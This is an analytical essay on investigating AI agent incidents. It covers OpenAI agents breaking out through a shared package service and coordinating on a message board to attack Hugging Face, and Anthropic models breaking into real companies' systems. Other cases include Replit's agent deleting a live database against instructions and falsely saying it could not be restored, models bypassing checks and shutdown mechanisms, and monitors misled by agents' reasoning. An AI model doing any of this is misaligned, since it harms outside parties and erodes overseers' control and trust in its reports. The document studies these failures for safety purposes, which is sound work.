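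The third link in the first chain is the weakest. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's conference talk, shows that the company began training a "highly persistent" model on June 11, while messages from earlier models were still in the package service. The model could have learned the habit from those messages, but the timeline doesn't prove that it did. OpenAI also found that agents improvised other ways to communicate during training, and thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea.

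### Where an investigation stops

Both chains have five steps because the method is called five whys. The method has no rule for deciding when to stop, and an investigator could easily ask a sixth why. The runs shared a login by design, in an environment that OpenAI says balanced security against usefulness, given the threat as it then understood it. Training sometimes rewarded cheating because OpenAI runs so many training tasks that it struggles to make sure each one can be solved honestly. The next answers might concern deadlines, staffing or competition between AI companies.

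Investigators tend to stop at a cause their organisation is willing to change. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes hospital teams that stop at "a cause of mutual convenience" and leave out causes that seem beyond the hospital's power to fix. Concentrating on causes that someone can remove is sensible, but readers need to know whether the investigator stopped because the evidence ran out or because the next answer was awkward.

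An investigator's starting assumptions matter as much as where the investigation stops. In 2009 the safety researchers Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel studied eight manuals for accident investigators. Every manual contained an assumption about how accidents happen, and the researchers argued that investigators find the kinds of cause their manual leads them to look for, which they called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Those causes become a list of separate problems to fix, so the assumption also shapes the repairs. The study examined manuals, not completed investigations, so it is more direct evidence of what investigators are told to look for than of what they find.

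Reactions to the Hugging Face incident show that the cause people find can depend on what they look for, even when they largely agree on the facts. The security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, looked for a missing barrier and found a failure of security design. OpenAI isolated its agents from each other but let all of them reach one shared service with network access, a mistake that security engineers have known about for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay from a blog that often covers AI risk, focuses on the AI's mistaken goal and calls the same events a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers didn't intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't.

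The dates an investigation covers also limit the causes it can find. The outside inquiry by Wijk and colleagues covered June 26 to July 13, so it excluded the May training runs. The investigators could describe in detail how agents behaved, but would have had difficulty tracing where the behaviour began.

### Hospital evidence on weak repairs

Medicine has the most evidence on what happens after a root cause analysis, because many health systems have required them for years. Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. Staff noticed the mistake afterwards, and the surgeon replaced the lens safely. Investigators found that the surgeon and an assistant had each brought a lens into the operating room, that the assistant's was the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol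 that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained its staff, improved its paperwork and put up a poster about double checks.

A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital put the wrong lens into a different patient. This time the surgeon had chosen the lens. After the first error, investigators had named the presence of a second lens in the room as a cause, but none of the fixes that Peerally and colleagues list would have kept a wrong lens out of the room. The fixes were instructions to be more careful, and the new protocol relied more heavily on one person being right.

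Safety specialists rank fixes higher the less they rely on people being careful. The strongest remove the hazard, weaker ones put a physical guard in front of it, and the weakest warn people about it. Hospital researchers use similar scales. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), for example, sorted recommendations from Hong Kong's public hospitals into strong, medium and weak in *Our first review*.

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, counted the repairs that one large American teaching hospital proposed. The hospital carried out 302 root cause analyses between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of them, the teams proposed no repair. The other 106 produced 499 proposals, or 4.7 each on average. (The paper's abstract gives 731, but its percentages fit 499.)

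| Proposed repair | Share of 499 |
|---|---|
| Training | 20.0% |
| Change to a process | 19.6% |
| Reminder of an existing policy | 15.2% |
| Change to a policy | 8.8% |
| Counselling | 6.8% |
| Change to the physical environment | 4.8% |
| Change to computer systems | 4.6% |

Training, reminders and counselling made up 42 per cent of the proposals, while changes to the physical environment and computer systems made up about 9 per cent. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team wrote that its counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence" and blamed human error. Its fix was to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings.

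During those eight years, the hospital analysed 25 cases of objects left inside patients, and new cases kept occurring. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that weak repairs were the reason. This is plausible, but the figures aren't enough to establish it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases in eight years is roughly one in 11,000 operations. Nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the analyses, and Kellogg and colleagues didn't check which repairs the hospital carried out. In other studies cited by Peerally and colleagues, hospitals implemented between 45 and 70 per cent of recommended actions, so cases may have continued partly because some repairs were never made.

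Root cause analysis also seems to suit some events better than others. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a 2025 review of mental health care, reports that the method dominates the literature on investigations in that field, although investigators rarely find root causes. One study in the review argues that the method is a poor fit for rare and complex events such as suicide. A thousand agents attacking another company is also rare and complex, which is a reason to be wary of explaining it with a short causal chain.

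### The repair of July 5 and 6

OpenAI unintentionally tested one possible root cause. On July 5, while recovering from the outage, its responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they blocked the flaw that had given agents that control, removed the shared login from new runs and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog.

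The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. Later that day, it rejected three attempts by agents to reach outside addresses. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached a public website through the service. By 16:01 that day, agents had a new message board, which didn't require the old login.

OpenAI had removed the shared login, the cause at the end of the first chain, but the problem came back within two days when the agents took a different route. If a root cause is something whose removal prevents the incident from recurring, the shared login wasn't one.

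The repair partly worked as the responders intended. On July 9, agents tried to regain administrator control and failed. They did not succeed until July 13, when they used a different flaw that nobody at OpenAI had known about. A fair postmortem would credit the repair with closing one route to administrator control and add that agents could still reach the service, which could still reach the internet.

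The test also doesn't show that the shared login was harmless in May. If the first chain is right, the login mattered because it allowed earlier agents to build a message board while the research model was in training, and removing it in July could not undo what the model had already learned. With an agent, the effect of a cause can remain in the model after the cause is gone from the network, so a repair that would have worked in May may be useless by July.

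The test provides little evidence about the second chain, because OpenAI didn't run a differently trained model through the same flawed environment under controlled conditions. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined in, which suggests the problem wasn't unique to the research model, but those agents could read what the research model's agents had posted.

The responders' findings also fit the pattern Lundberg and colleagues described. The responders were investigating a security compromise, so they found and fixed a software flaw and exposed credentials. OpenAI calls the wiping of the message board a "side effect" of the rebuild. The company lost a warning that agents were working together, and nobody had decided what to do about it.

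After July 19, OpenAI made much stronger repairs. It blocked ExploitGym from running, at first cut off all outside network access for the research sandboxes, and eventually removed the package service from that environment. On July 25 it stopped all use of the research model. These repairs removed hazards instead of guarding against one known route, but they also disrupted OpenAI's work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

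### Accounts with several causes

The best-known alternative to a single chain of causes is psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each slice is a defence, such as a firewall or a double check, and each hole is a weakness. Holes are either active failures, which are unsafe acts by people at the scene, or latent conditions, such as bad design or understaffing, which may have existed for years. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when they briefly line up and let a hazard pass through every slice.

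Adding defences helps, but it can help less than people expect if the defences share a weakness. If four defences each fail one time in ten, independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But if three of them always fail together because they depend on the same service, all four fail together one time in 100. OpenAI's agents used the same package service to exchange messages, gain administrator control and reach the internet, so one weak component undermined several defences. OpenAI now wants its controls to be independent of each other.

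The model fits agents less well in another respect, because it treats a hazard as something that passes through the holes by luck. The July agents were searching for holes. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70

When agents share a message board, one agent that gets past a defence can tell all the others how to do it. A defence that holds against 999 agents in 1,000 may therefore be a poor one.

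*How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a short essay by Richard Cook, argues that complex systems always contain many small faults, which change as people repair and alter the system. Defences and skilled staff usually keep these faults from causing harm. A disaster requires several faults to combine, and none is enough alone, so Cook considers it wrong to name one as the root cause. He argues that people do so because they want something definite to blame. He also warns that repairs aimed at the last accident do little to prevent the next one, which will probably involve a different combination of faults. Such repairs can also make the system more complicated.

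The events of July 8 support Cook's warning about repairs. The essay's general claim is harder to test, since the essay draws its principles from experience without much data. The claim is also of limited help to an engineer with a week to make repairs, because even if ten faults were all necessary for an incident, one may be much easier to remove than the others.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a more detailed procedure. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. People, software and organisations act as controllers that enforce a system's safety constraints. Each controller gives instructions, receives feedback and relies on a picture of what it controls. An accident can occur if that picture is wrong or the feedback never arrives, even when every part works as designed.

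CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the method for applying this model after an accident. It has five steps:

1. Collect the basic facts, and state the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what was supposed to enforce the constraint.
3. For each controller, find out what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed right given the information it had.
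4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or gradual change that nobody reviewed.
5. Recommend improvements, assign them, and arrange to check whether they work.

For the July break-in, the constraint is that agents under test must not act on anyone else's systems. The control structure includes the network restrictions, the monitoring tool and the on-call staff, but also the people who trained the model, chose the tasks and approved the restart.

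Step three is the most useful when applied to the July 7 restart. The response leaders knew that agents had compromised the package service and that responders had repaired it, so resuming could have looked reasonable. They did not know about the message board, which another team had seen an agent using in May. Applying step four then reveals a missing connection between that team and whoever approved the restart. A suitable recommendation would require staff to report any unauthorised contact between agents to the person who can stop or restart a run. OpenAI could test this by sending a mock report and checking whether it reaches that person.

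OpenAI's plan comes close to this recommendation. In it, OpenAI promises rules on which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate, explicitly including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who may approve a restart. Neither chain of five whys would have led to these rules.

CAST takes more time and skill than asking why five times, and there is little evidence that organisations using it have fewer accidents. Its practical advantage is that investigators must list every controller, including managers, before deciding which ones mattered.

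### A scheme for agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents involving tool-using language models into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The paper stresses that "cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

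One example is a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that researchers reported in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal private data. The failure can be described in three ways, each suggesting a different fix: the harness failed to filter the email (a system factor), an attacker had put it in the inbox (a contextual factor), and the model may have mistaken its text for a request from the user (a cognitive error).

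The same scheme sorts the July incident as follows.

| Group | Factors in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| System: training | Rewards for exploiting the environment and for improvised communication |
| System: instructions and harness | Light, generic instructions; no automatic review of risky actions |
| Contextual: task | 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved; very large allowances for reasoning |
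| Contextual: tools | A package service with unknown flaws that every sandbox could reach |
| Contextual: information | Messages from other agents; working credentials on the public internet |
| Cognitive: understanding | Agents assumed that OpenAI's scorer worked like the published version |
| Cognitive: decision-making | Agents accepted other agents' goals and permissions as valid |

The last row describes one of the clearest episodes in OpenAI's account. An agent preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The five whys omit this episode, though it suggests a specific fix, training agents to reject permission from anyone without the authority to give it.

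The scheme covers more factors than either chain of whys and helps investigators avoid stopping at the model or at the network. It also separates conditions that were in place before the run from mistakes made during it. However, sorting factors into rows doesn't show that they caused the incident or how much each one mattered. Experiments on the model are needed to test whether the training row explains the agents' behaviour.

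The scheme also has a large gap where the developer's organisation should be, so it cannot classify the internal team's observation in May, the on-call advice in June or the restart in July. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, whose four levels include organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but their own categories cover only the agent and its surroundings. The influence of other agents fits awkwardly too, because the nearest category covers malicious text planted by an attacker, whereas OpenAI's agents were influencing each other.

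The list is explicitly not exhaustive, so an investigator can reasonably add to it. One new group should cover people's decisions (who knew what, who could stop the run, and why they didn't), and another should cover interaction between agents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that judging whether an organisation's choices contributed requires technical logs and evidence about safeguards, assumptions and approvals. Without an organisational category, investigators may never ask for that evidence.

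### Choosing what to repair

Some experienced practitioners defend root cause analysis. In *How root cause analysis can improve patient safety* (2010), Wachter calls an intensified programme of these analyses the most important safety change his San Francisco medical centre had made. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017) defends the method against criticism by Peerally and Kellogg. These are opinions rather than measurements, but even Peerally and colleagues think the method has promise and mainly object to how hospitals use it. Root cause analysis can also look for more than one cause. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation* (2025), a study of care homes, describes a version that assumes from the start that several causes added up.

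A better argument for ranking causes is that nobody can fix everything at once. An unranked list of 25 contributing factors can leave a team as badly off as naming a single wrong cause would, and it lets managers choose the factors that are cheapest to fix.

Some failures also have one dominant cause that engineers can fix. In Google's Shakespeare example, repairing the leak prevents the outage no matter how many people search for a new sonnet. Closing the overlooked internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests would very probably have prevented all three break-ins, whatever the models' tendencies, and that fix shouldn't wait for a study of the company's culture. But the models' tendency to attack real targets would still matter in settings where they need internet access, so a dominant cause may explain failures in only one setting.

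Investigators have to rank repairs in combination, because the value of each depends on which other problems remain unfixed. Suppose agents can escape by two routes, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of an escape in a given month. The overall chance of an escape is 75 per cent with both routes open, 50 per cent with one closed, and zero with both closed. The second repair therefore looks twice as effective as the first, even though the routes are identical. A repair that closes both routes, such as removing the service they run through, may be worth much more than the effort it takes would suggest.

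The hospital ranking of strong and weak repairs needs some adjustment for agents. A reminder is a weak repair for a nurse, who may forget it on a busy night. Standing instructions to a model resemble a reminder, but OpenAI found in a test that its product's instructions and harness together could cut infrastructure attacks more than a hundredfold, which is too large an effect to call weak. Even so, this doesn't remove the hazard. If about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a hundredfold cut would still leave about seven, and a single agent can do serious damage.

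Monitoring needs a similar check. OpenAI says that its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved the system to detect this kind of behaviour after learning what happened, so the claim is weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident. An alert also doesn't stop an agent by itself, as the one on June 27 showed. The stronger part of the repair is OpenAI's new rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

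Beside each repair, a postmortem can state how the incident could still happen once the repair is in place. For July 6, OpenAI's entry might have read: "The known flaw is blocked and new runs no longer share a login. Agents can still reach the package service, and the package service can still reach the internet." Whoever approved the restart the next day would then have had to decide whether that remaining access was acceptable.

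## An agent's stated reasons and the causes of its actions

Whether a fix works can depend on why the agent acted. If an agent attacked a real company because it mistook the company for part of a test, clearer instructions may prevent another attack, but they won't if the agent would have attacked anyway. Agents write down reasons as they work, and postmortem writers may be tempted to present those reasons as the explanation. Anthropic did this in its July 30 account of three break-ins, then withdrew the inference in September.

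Investigators need separate evidence for what an agent did, what it wrote at the time, what it says when asked later, and what caused the action. The table covers these four points for Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that published a harmful software package.

| Question | Evidence | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Recorded actions, checked against other systems' logs | It published a harmful package on a public registry. |
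| What did it write while acting? | Chain of thought | It wrote that it was using a simulated internet. |
| What does it say when asked? | Answers to an investigator's questions | It put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then at 1 to 2 per cent when challenged. |
| What caused the action? | Experiments that change one condition | Strong hints that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour, but a plain statement did. |

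### How people explain their choices

People also give reasons that don't match the causes of what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

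Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by drawing on general ideas about what usually causes such choices. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only heard about the situation named much the same causes as the people who had been in it. The explanation can still be right if the general idea happens to fit the case. People are fairly reliable about what they were paying attention to or hoping for, but less so about what made them act.

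When a model answers questions after an incident, it works mainly from the transcript and writes a new account that fits it. An outsider with the same transcript might write an equally convincing one. But investigators can control the model's situation and see what changes its choice, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the stockings.

### A confession from Replit's agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error of judgement. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but the restore function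 worked when he tried it.

The confession mixed claims that need different evidence. Logs can show that the agent deleted the database. Lemkin could check the claim about recovery by attempting a recovery, and the claim was false. Nothing in the confession supports the claim that the agent panicked, though a person might naturally say that after doing something rash. The agent's apologetic tone didn't make any of these claims more accurate.

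Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Those repairs address two causes that the agent's confession left out, and a postmortem based on the confession could easily have missed them. The agent could reach live data while developing the app, and the ban on changes was only an instruction.

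### What Anthropic inferred in July

Anthropic's July 30 post relied on reasoning that the models wrote during the runs, before anyone had asked them to explain themselves, which is better evidence than a confession. The prompts had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation", and called such beliefs arguably reasonable. This supported its conclusion that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

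The post also contained evidence against this reading. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It never returned to the question. News coverage repeated the inference without the doubts. For example, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as uploading the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

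In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That was a good reason to publish before finishing the investigation, but writing that the models had *described* their surroundings as a simulation would have taken no longer.

### Testing what Mythos 5 had written

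For the September assessment, Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could tell if the evidence it had seen was real. It showed fresh sessions of the model each result from the run on its own and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh sessions classified 79 per cent of the results as real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real for only 1 per cent of its actions, called it simulated for 72 per cent, and not addressed the question for 27 per cent.

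This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The fresh sessions had to answer a question that the original model could ignore, and they hadn't spent hours working under an instruction that there was no internet. A person who trusted that instruction would also read ambiguous evidence differently. But even excluding the actions where the model took no position, it called the evidence real only about 1.5 per cent of the time, so those actions alone can't explain the gap.

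Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief affected what the model did. Its researchers took two points in the transcript from before the upload, edited the evidence to make the internet look more real or more fake, and let the model continue for five turns. If Mythos 5 had acted because it thought the internet was fake, signs that the internet was real should have made the model more cautious.

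At the later point, when the model was about to commit to its plan, making the evidence more realistic raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. The model acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of reruns with either version of the evidence. In one rerun it wrote that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

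This changed only when the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The July explanation was therefore partly right, because ruling out a simulation did stop the upload. But the model carried on even without being confident that it was in a simulation, as long as that remained possible.

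Another experiment found that the position of an instruction, like the position of the stockings, had a large effect that would be hard to discover by reading the model's reasons. The researchers inserted a reminder to act only on systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40 per cent when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped.

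These experiments have limits. Another Claude model invented the results of the actions in the longer reruns, and AI graders classified much of the output. Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than exact rates, since a badly calibrated grader should affect every condition similarly. The reruns also began partway through a run, so they measure how the model continued more than what it would have done from the start.

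### Questioning the model

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of its answers that they might. The share fell to about 15 per cent over the next 180 or so actions and was near zero when the model published the package. Much later, after the harness had replaced part of the transcript with a summary, it rose to about 30 per cent. An investigator who asked only once could get a different answer depending on when they asked.

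The model normally acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers, but in 27 per cent when the researchers promised in the question that operators wouldn't read the reply. In 56 per cent of the cases where it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

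Interview questions can lead a model towards a particular answer. Opus 4.7, which attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, answered yes 75 per cent of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no authorisation. The follow-up also asked what it should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant, which hinted at the expected answer. A postmortem that quoted only one of these replies could present the model as honestly mistaken or as knowingly breaking the rules.

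Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces text, offers evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of them the tool's output contained a sign that the environment was real. That might mean the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak support for its other findings. Neither the model's account nor the tool's output is enough to settle what the model believed.

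### One reason that held up and one lucky stop

Testing sometimes supports a model's stated reason. Opus 4.7 had written that its target, a company, was real but part of the exercise. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still engaged with it in about 67 per cent of reruns, compared with 69 per cent without the record. When the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23 per cent, and the model almost always limited itself to reading. A stronger note from the operator stopped it completely. Consistent with its stated reason, the model's actions depended on whether the attack seemed authorised, though it almost never checked whether it was.

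In July, Anthropic had drawn some optimism from the internal research model, which stopped by itself after recognising a real company. But when researchers reran the model from the same point in the transcript, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, which made the original stop look more like luck. The model always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when they changed the company's name to a fictional one. So evidence that the company was real did affect the model's behaviour, but the model usually failed to act on it.

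The 5.5 per cent figure doesn't show how long the attack would have continued. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would have had about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945^10). If a model that ignored the evidence once would keep ignoring it, the chance would be much lower. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

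### Did newer models behave better?

To look beyond a handful of transcripts, Anthropic built a simulated hacking test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a harmful package or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Two newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

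That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but the models have not improved steadily over time. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored 21 and 22 per cent, lower than both of the newest models. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. The replication is stronger evidence that Mythos 5 is unusually bad than that each new model will be safer.

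The percentages don't predict how often any of these models would attack someone in ordinary use, because an automated examiner was actively trying to bring out bad behaviour. The newer models caused severe harm only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case. This is a problem for researchers, because a safe copy of an incident can't include the real environment that made the original dangerous.

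### Two accounts of the damage

The September assessment also described the harm more fully than the July post had.

| Incident | July 30 account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Downloaded all users' email addresses, took chat histories, altered records and deleted a user account |
| Mythos 5 | Used a security company's credentials to reach more of its systems; tried to obtain money for a phone number | Reached that company's live database; tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency; was preparing another harmful package when time ran out |
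| Internal research model | Compromised one company's application | Also downloaded files and left a remote-control script |

The transcript recorded that the agent deleted an account, so investigators didn't need an interpretability tool to report it. Yet readers of Anthropic's July post would have pictured data theft, not deletion. Anthropic published that post, its first on the incidents, only six days after identifying them and may not have examined every run closely by then. A preliminary postmortem can reduce the risk of misleading readers by stating which kinds of damage the investigators have checked for and which they haven't.

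Part of the later account was more reassuring. In July, readers learned that 15 real systems had run the Mythos 5 package. By September, Anthropic believed that all 15 belonged to security companies that had deliberately installed it in isolated environments to inspect it. In July the company called the Opus 4.7 break-in the most serious in its impact, while in September it was most concerned about Mythos 5's behaviour. Those judgements are compatible, because a model can behave recklessly and happen to do less damage.

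### When an alarming explanation fails

An investigator who stops trusting a model's innocent explanations may become too ready to believe sinister ones. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay arguing for "model forensics" (investigating why a model took a harmful action), lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation.

In one case, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions not to. Researchers found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, disappeared once the instructions made this clear. In another case, researchers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in search results, and Claude Opus 4.5 made up different results. Closer inspection showed that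 the model was treating the planted text as a hijacking attempt, which its training had taught it to ignore, although it had appeared to be deceiving the user to protect the company.

The essay's own research on the model Kimi K2 Thinking shows how to test a less flattering motive. The model had to add an automatic check to some code and save its work, but existing errors, which can number in the hundreds in a task like this, blocked the save. In 13 per cent of runs, the model got round the check instead of fixing them. If it was avoiding work, it would have cheated less when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it would sometimes have advised someone else to leave the errors alone, and it never did. The researchers concluded that the model was being lazy. They found no sign that it tried to hide this, but cautioned that their test could have missed it.

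The ten cases were chosen for the essay to prove that alarming behaviour can be harmless, so they don't show how often it is. Some of the explanations are only partly reassuring. Removing one instruction cut the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a test from 86 to 18 per cent, but that instruction doesn't explain the blackmail that remained. In another case, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, acted too aggressively because it was excessively eager to finish the user's task. That explanation involves no malice, but the behaviour it describes can still be dangerous. In September, Anthropic cited reckless behaviour by the same model as a milder form of what went wrong in the break-ins.

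### Misconfigured or misaligned?

An incident can easily involve both a misconfigured test environment and a misaligned model. Anthropic's break-ins required both an open internet connection and models that would attack real companies.

Mythos 5 also acted against outsiders in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic noted in August that the internet access in those tests was deliberate. An accidental connection was therefore not necessary for this model to act against real targets.

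The two kinds of failure interacted closely in a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and recognised that it could no longer complete the task. It tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. It tried seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's system. In a related experiment, Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to quit without penalty, and that model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A simple change to the harness might have prevented the break-in, but the early version of Opus 4.6 still shouldn't have broken into someone else's system when it couldn't quit.

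*If we had a misalignment warning shot* offers a more useful distinction, between misalignment and mistakes. A model makes a mistake when it causes harm without realising it, and is misaligned when it knows that an action goes against what the user wants and does it anyway. The distinction affects which fix will work. A simple filter that asks for approval may stop a confused model from deleting something important, but a model that is deliberately avoiding oversight may find a way round the filter.

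Mythos 5 doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its answers about real-world harm changed so much over the run. Recklessness describes it better, and an investigator can identify recklessness without deciding what the model really believed. Someone who sincerely thinks a database is probably a copy, but sees a 5 per cent chance that it is live, is reckless if they delete it without checking. Mythos 5 repeatedly acknowledged a risk of this kind but carried on without ever systematically testing whether the internet was real.

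### What "believed" can mean

It may not always make sense to attribute a single belief to a model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model might represent one belief at one point in a text and a different one at another, or that one part of the model might drive an action while another represents disapproval. For practical purposes, the essay treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations.

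A postmortem can attribute an action to a belief if the agent acts differently when that belief changes. "Opus 4.7 treated the company as a permitted target" meets this standard, because the model mostly stopped when it learned that it had no permission. "Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation" does not meet it as it stands, because weakening the stated belief barely changed the behaviour. It would be more accurate to write what investigators observed, which is that Mythos 5 described the internet as simulated, carried on when the evidence made this unlikely, and mostly stopped when told outright that the internet was real.

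Writers can still use "believed" for convenience if they have explained what they mean by it. The word is a problem when they use it to present a quotation from the chain of thought as a fact about the cause, especially one that excuses the company or its model.

### Reasons that persuade the reviewer

AI reviewers can also rely too heavily on an agent's stated reasons. Anthropic ran its after-the-fact monitoring system on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The monitor treated the activity as allowed because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

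Removing the reasoning from a transcript can make harm harder to detect. The same system would have caught the internal research model mainly because its reasoning described the harm. A careful review could therefore run a monitor on the transcript with and without the reasoning and have a person examine the places where the results differ.

Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem when investigating the Hugging Face attack, where GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. One of the agents in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, with an innocent-sounding description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the concern might be overstated, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that the reviewers were lying, but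 warned that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

OpenAI and the outside investigators gave different explanations for the break-in, and both relied mostly on what the agents had written. On July 21, OpenAI wrote that its models had broken in "to obtain test solutions" and were "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. That explanation spread quickly. A day later, Willison (2026) wrote that the model had done it to cheat "by stealing the answers".

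In its August technical report, OpenAI still wrote that the agents had looked for solutions online. In the companion post, it called this "a primary driver", but also described agents that already had their flags and kept attacking to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues put that second motive first.

The figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An AI reviewer tagged each agent's stated reasons, and an agent could have several tags. It tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' runs, so at least 86 had both tags. When the reviewer had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for roughly 60 per cent and solutions or runs for roughly 30 per cent.

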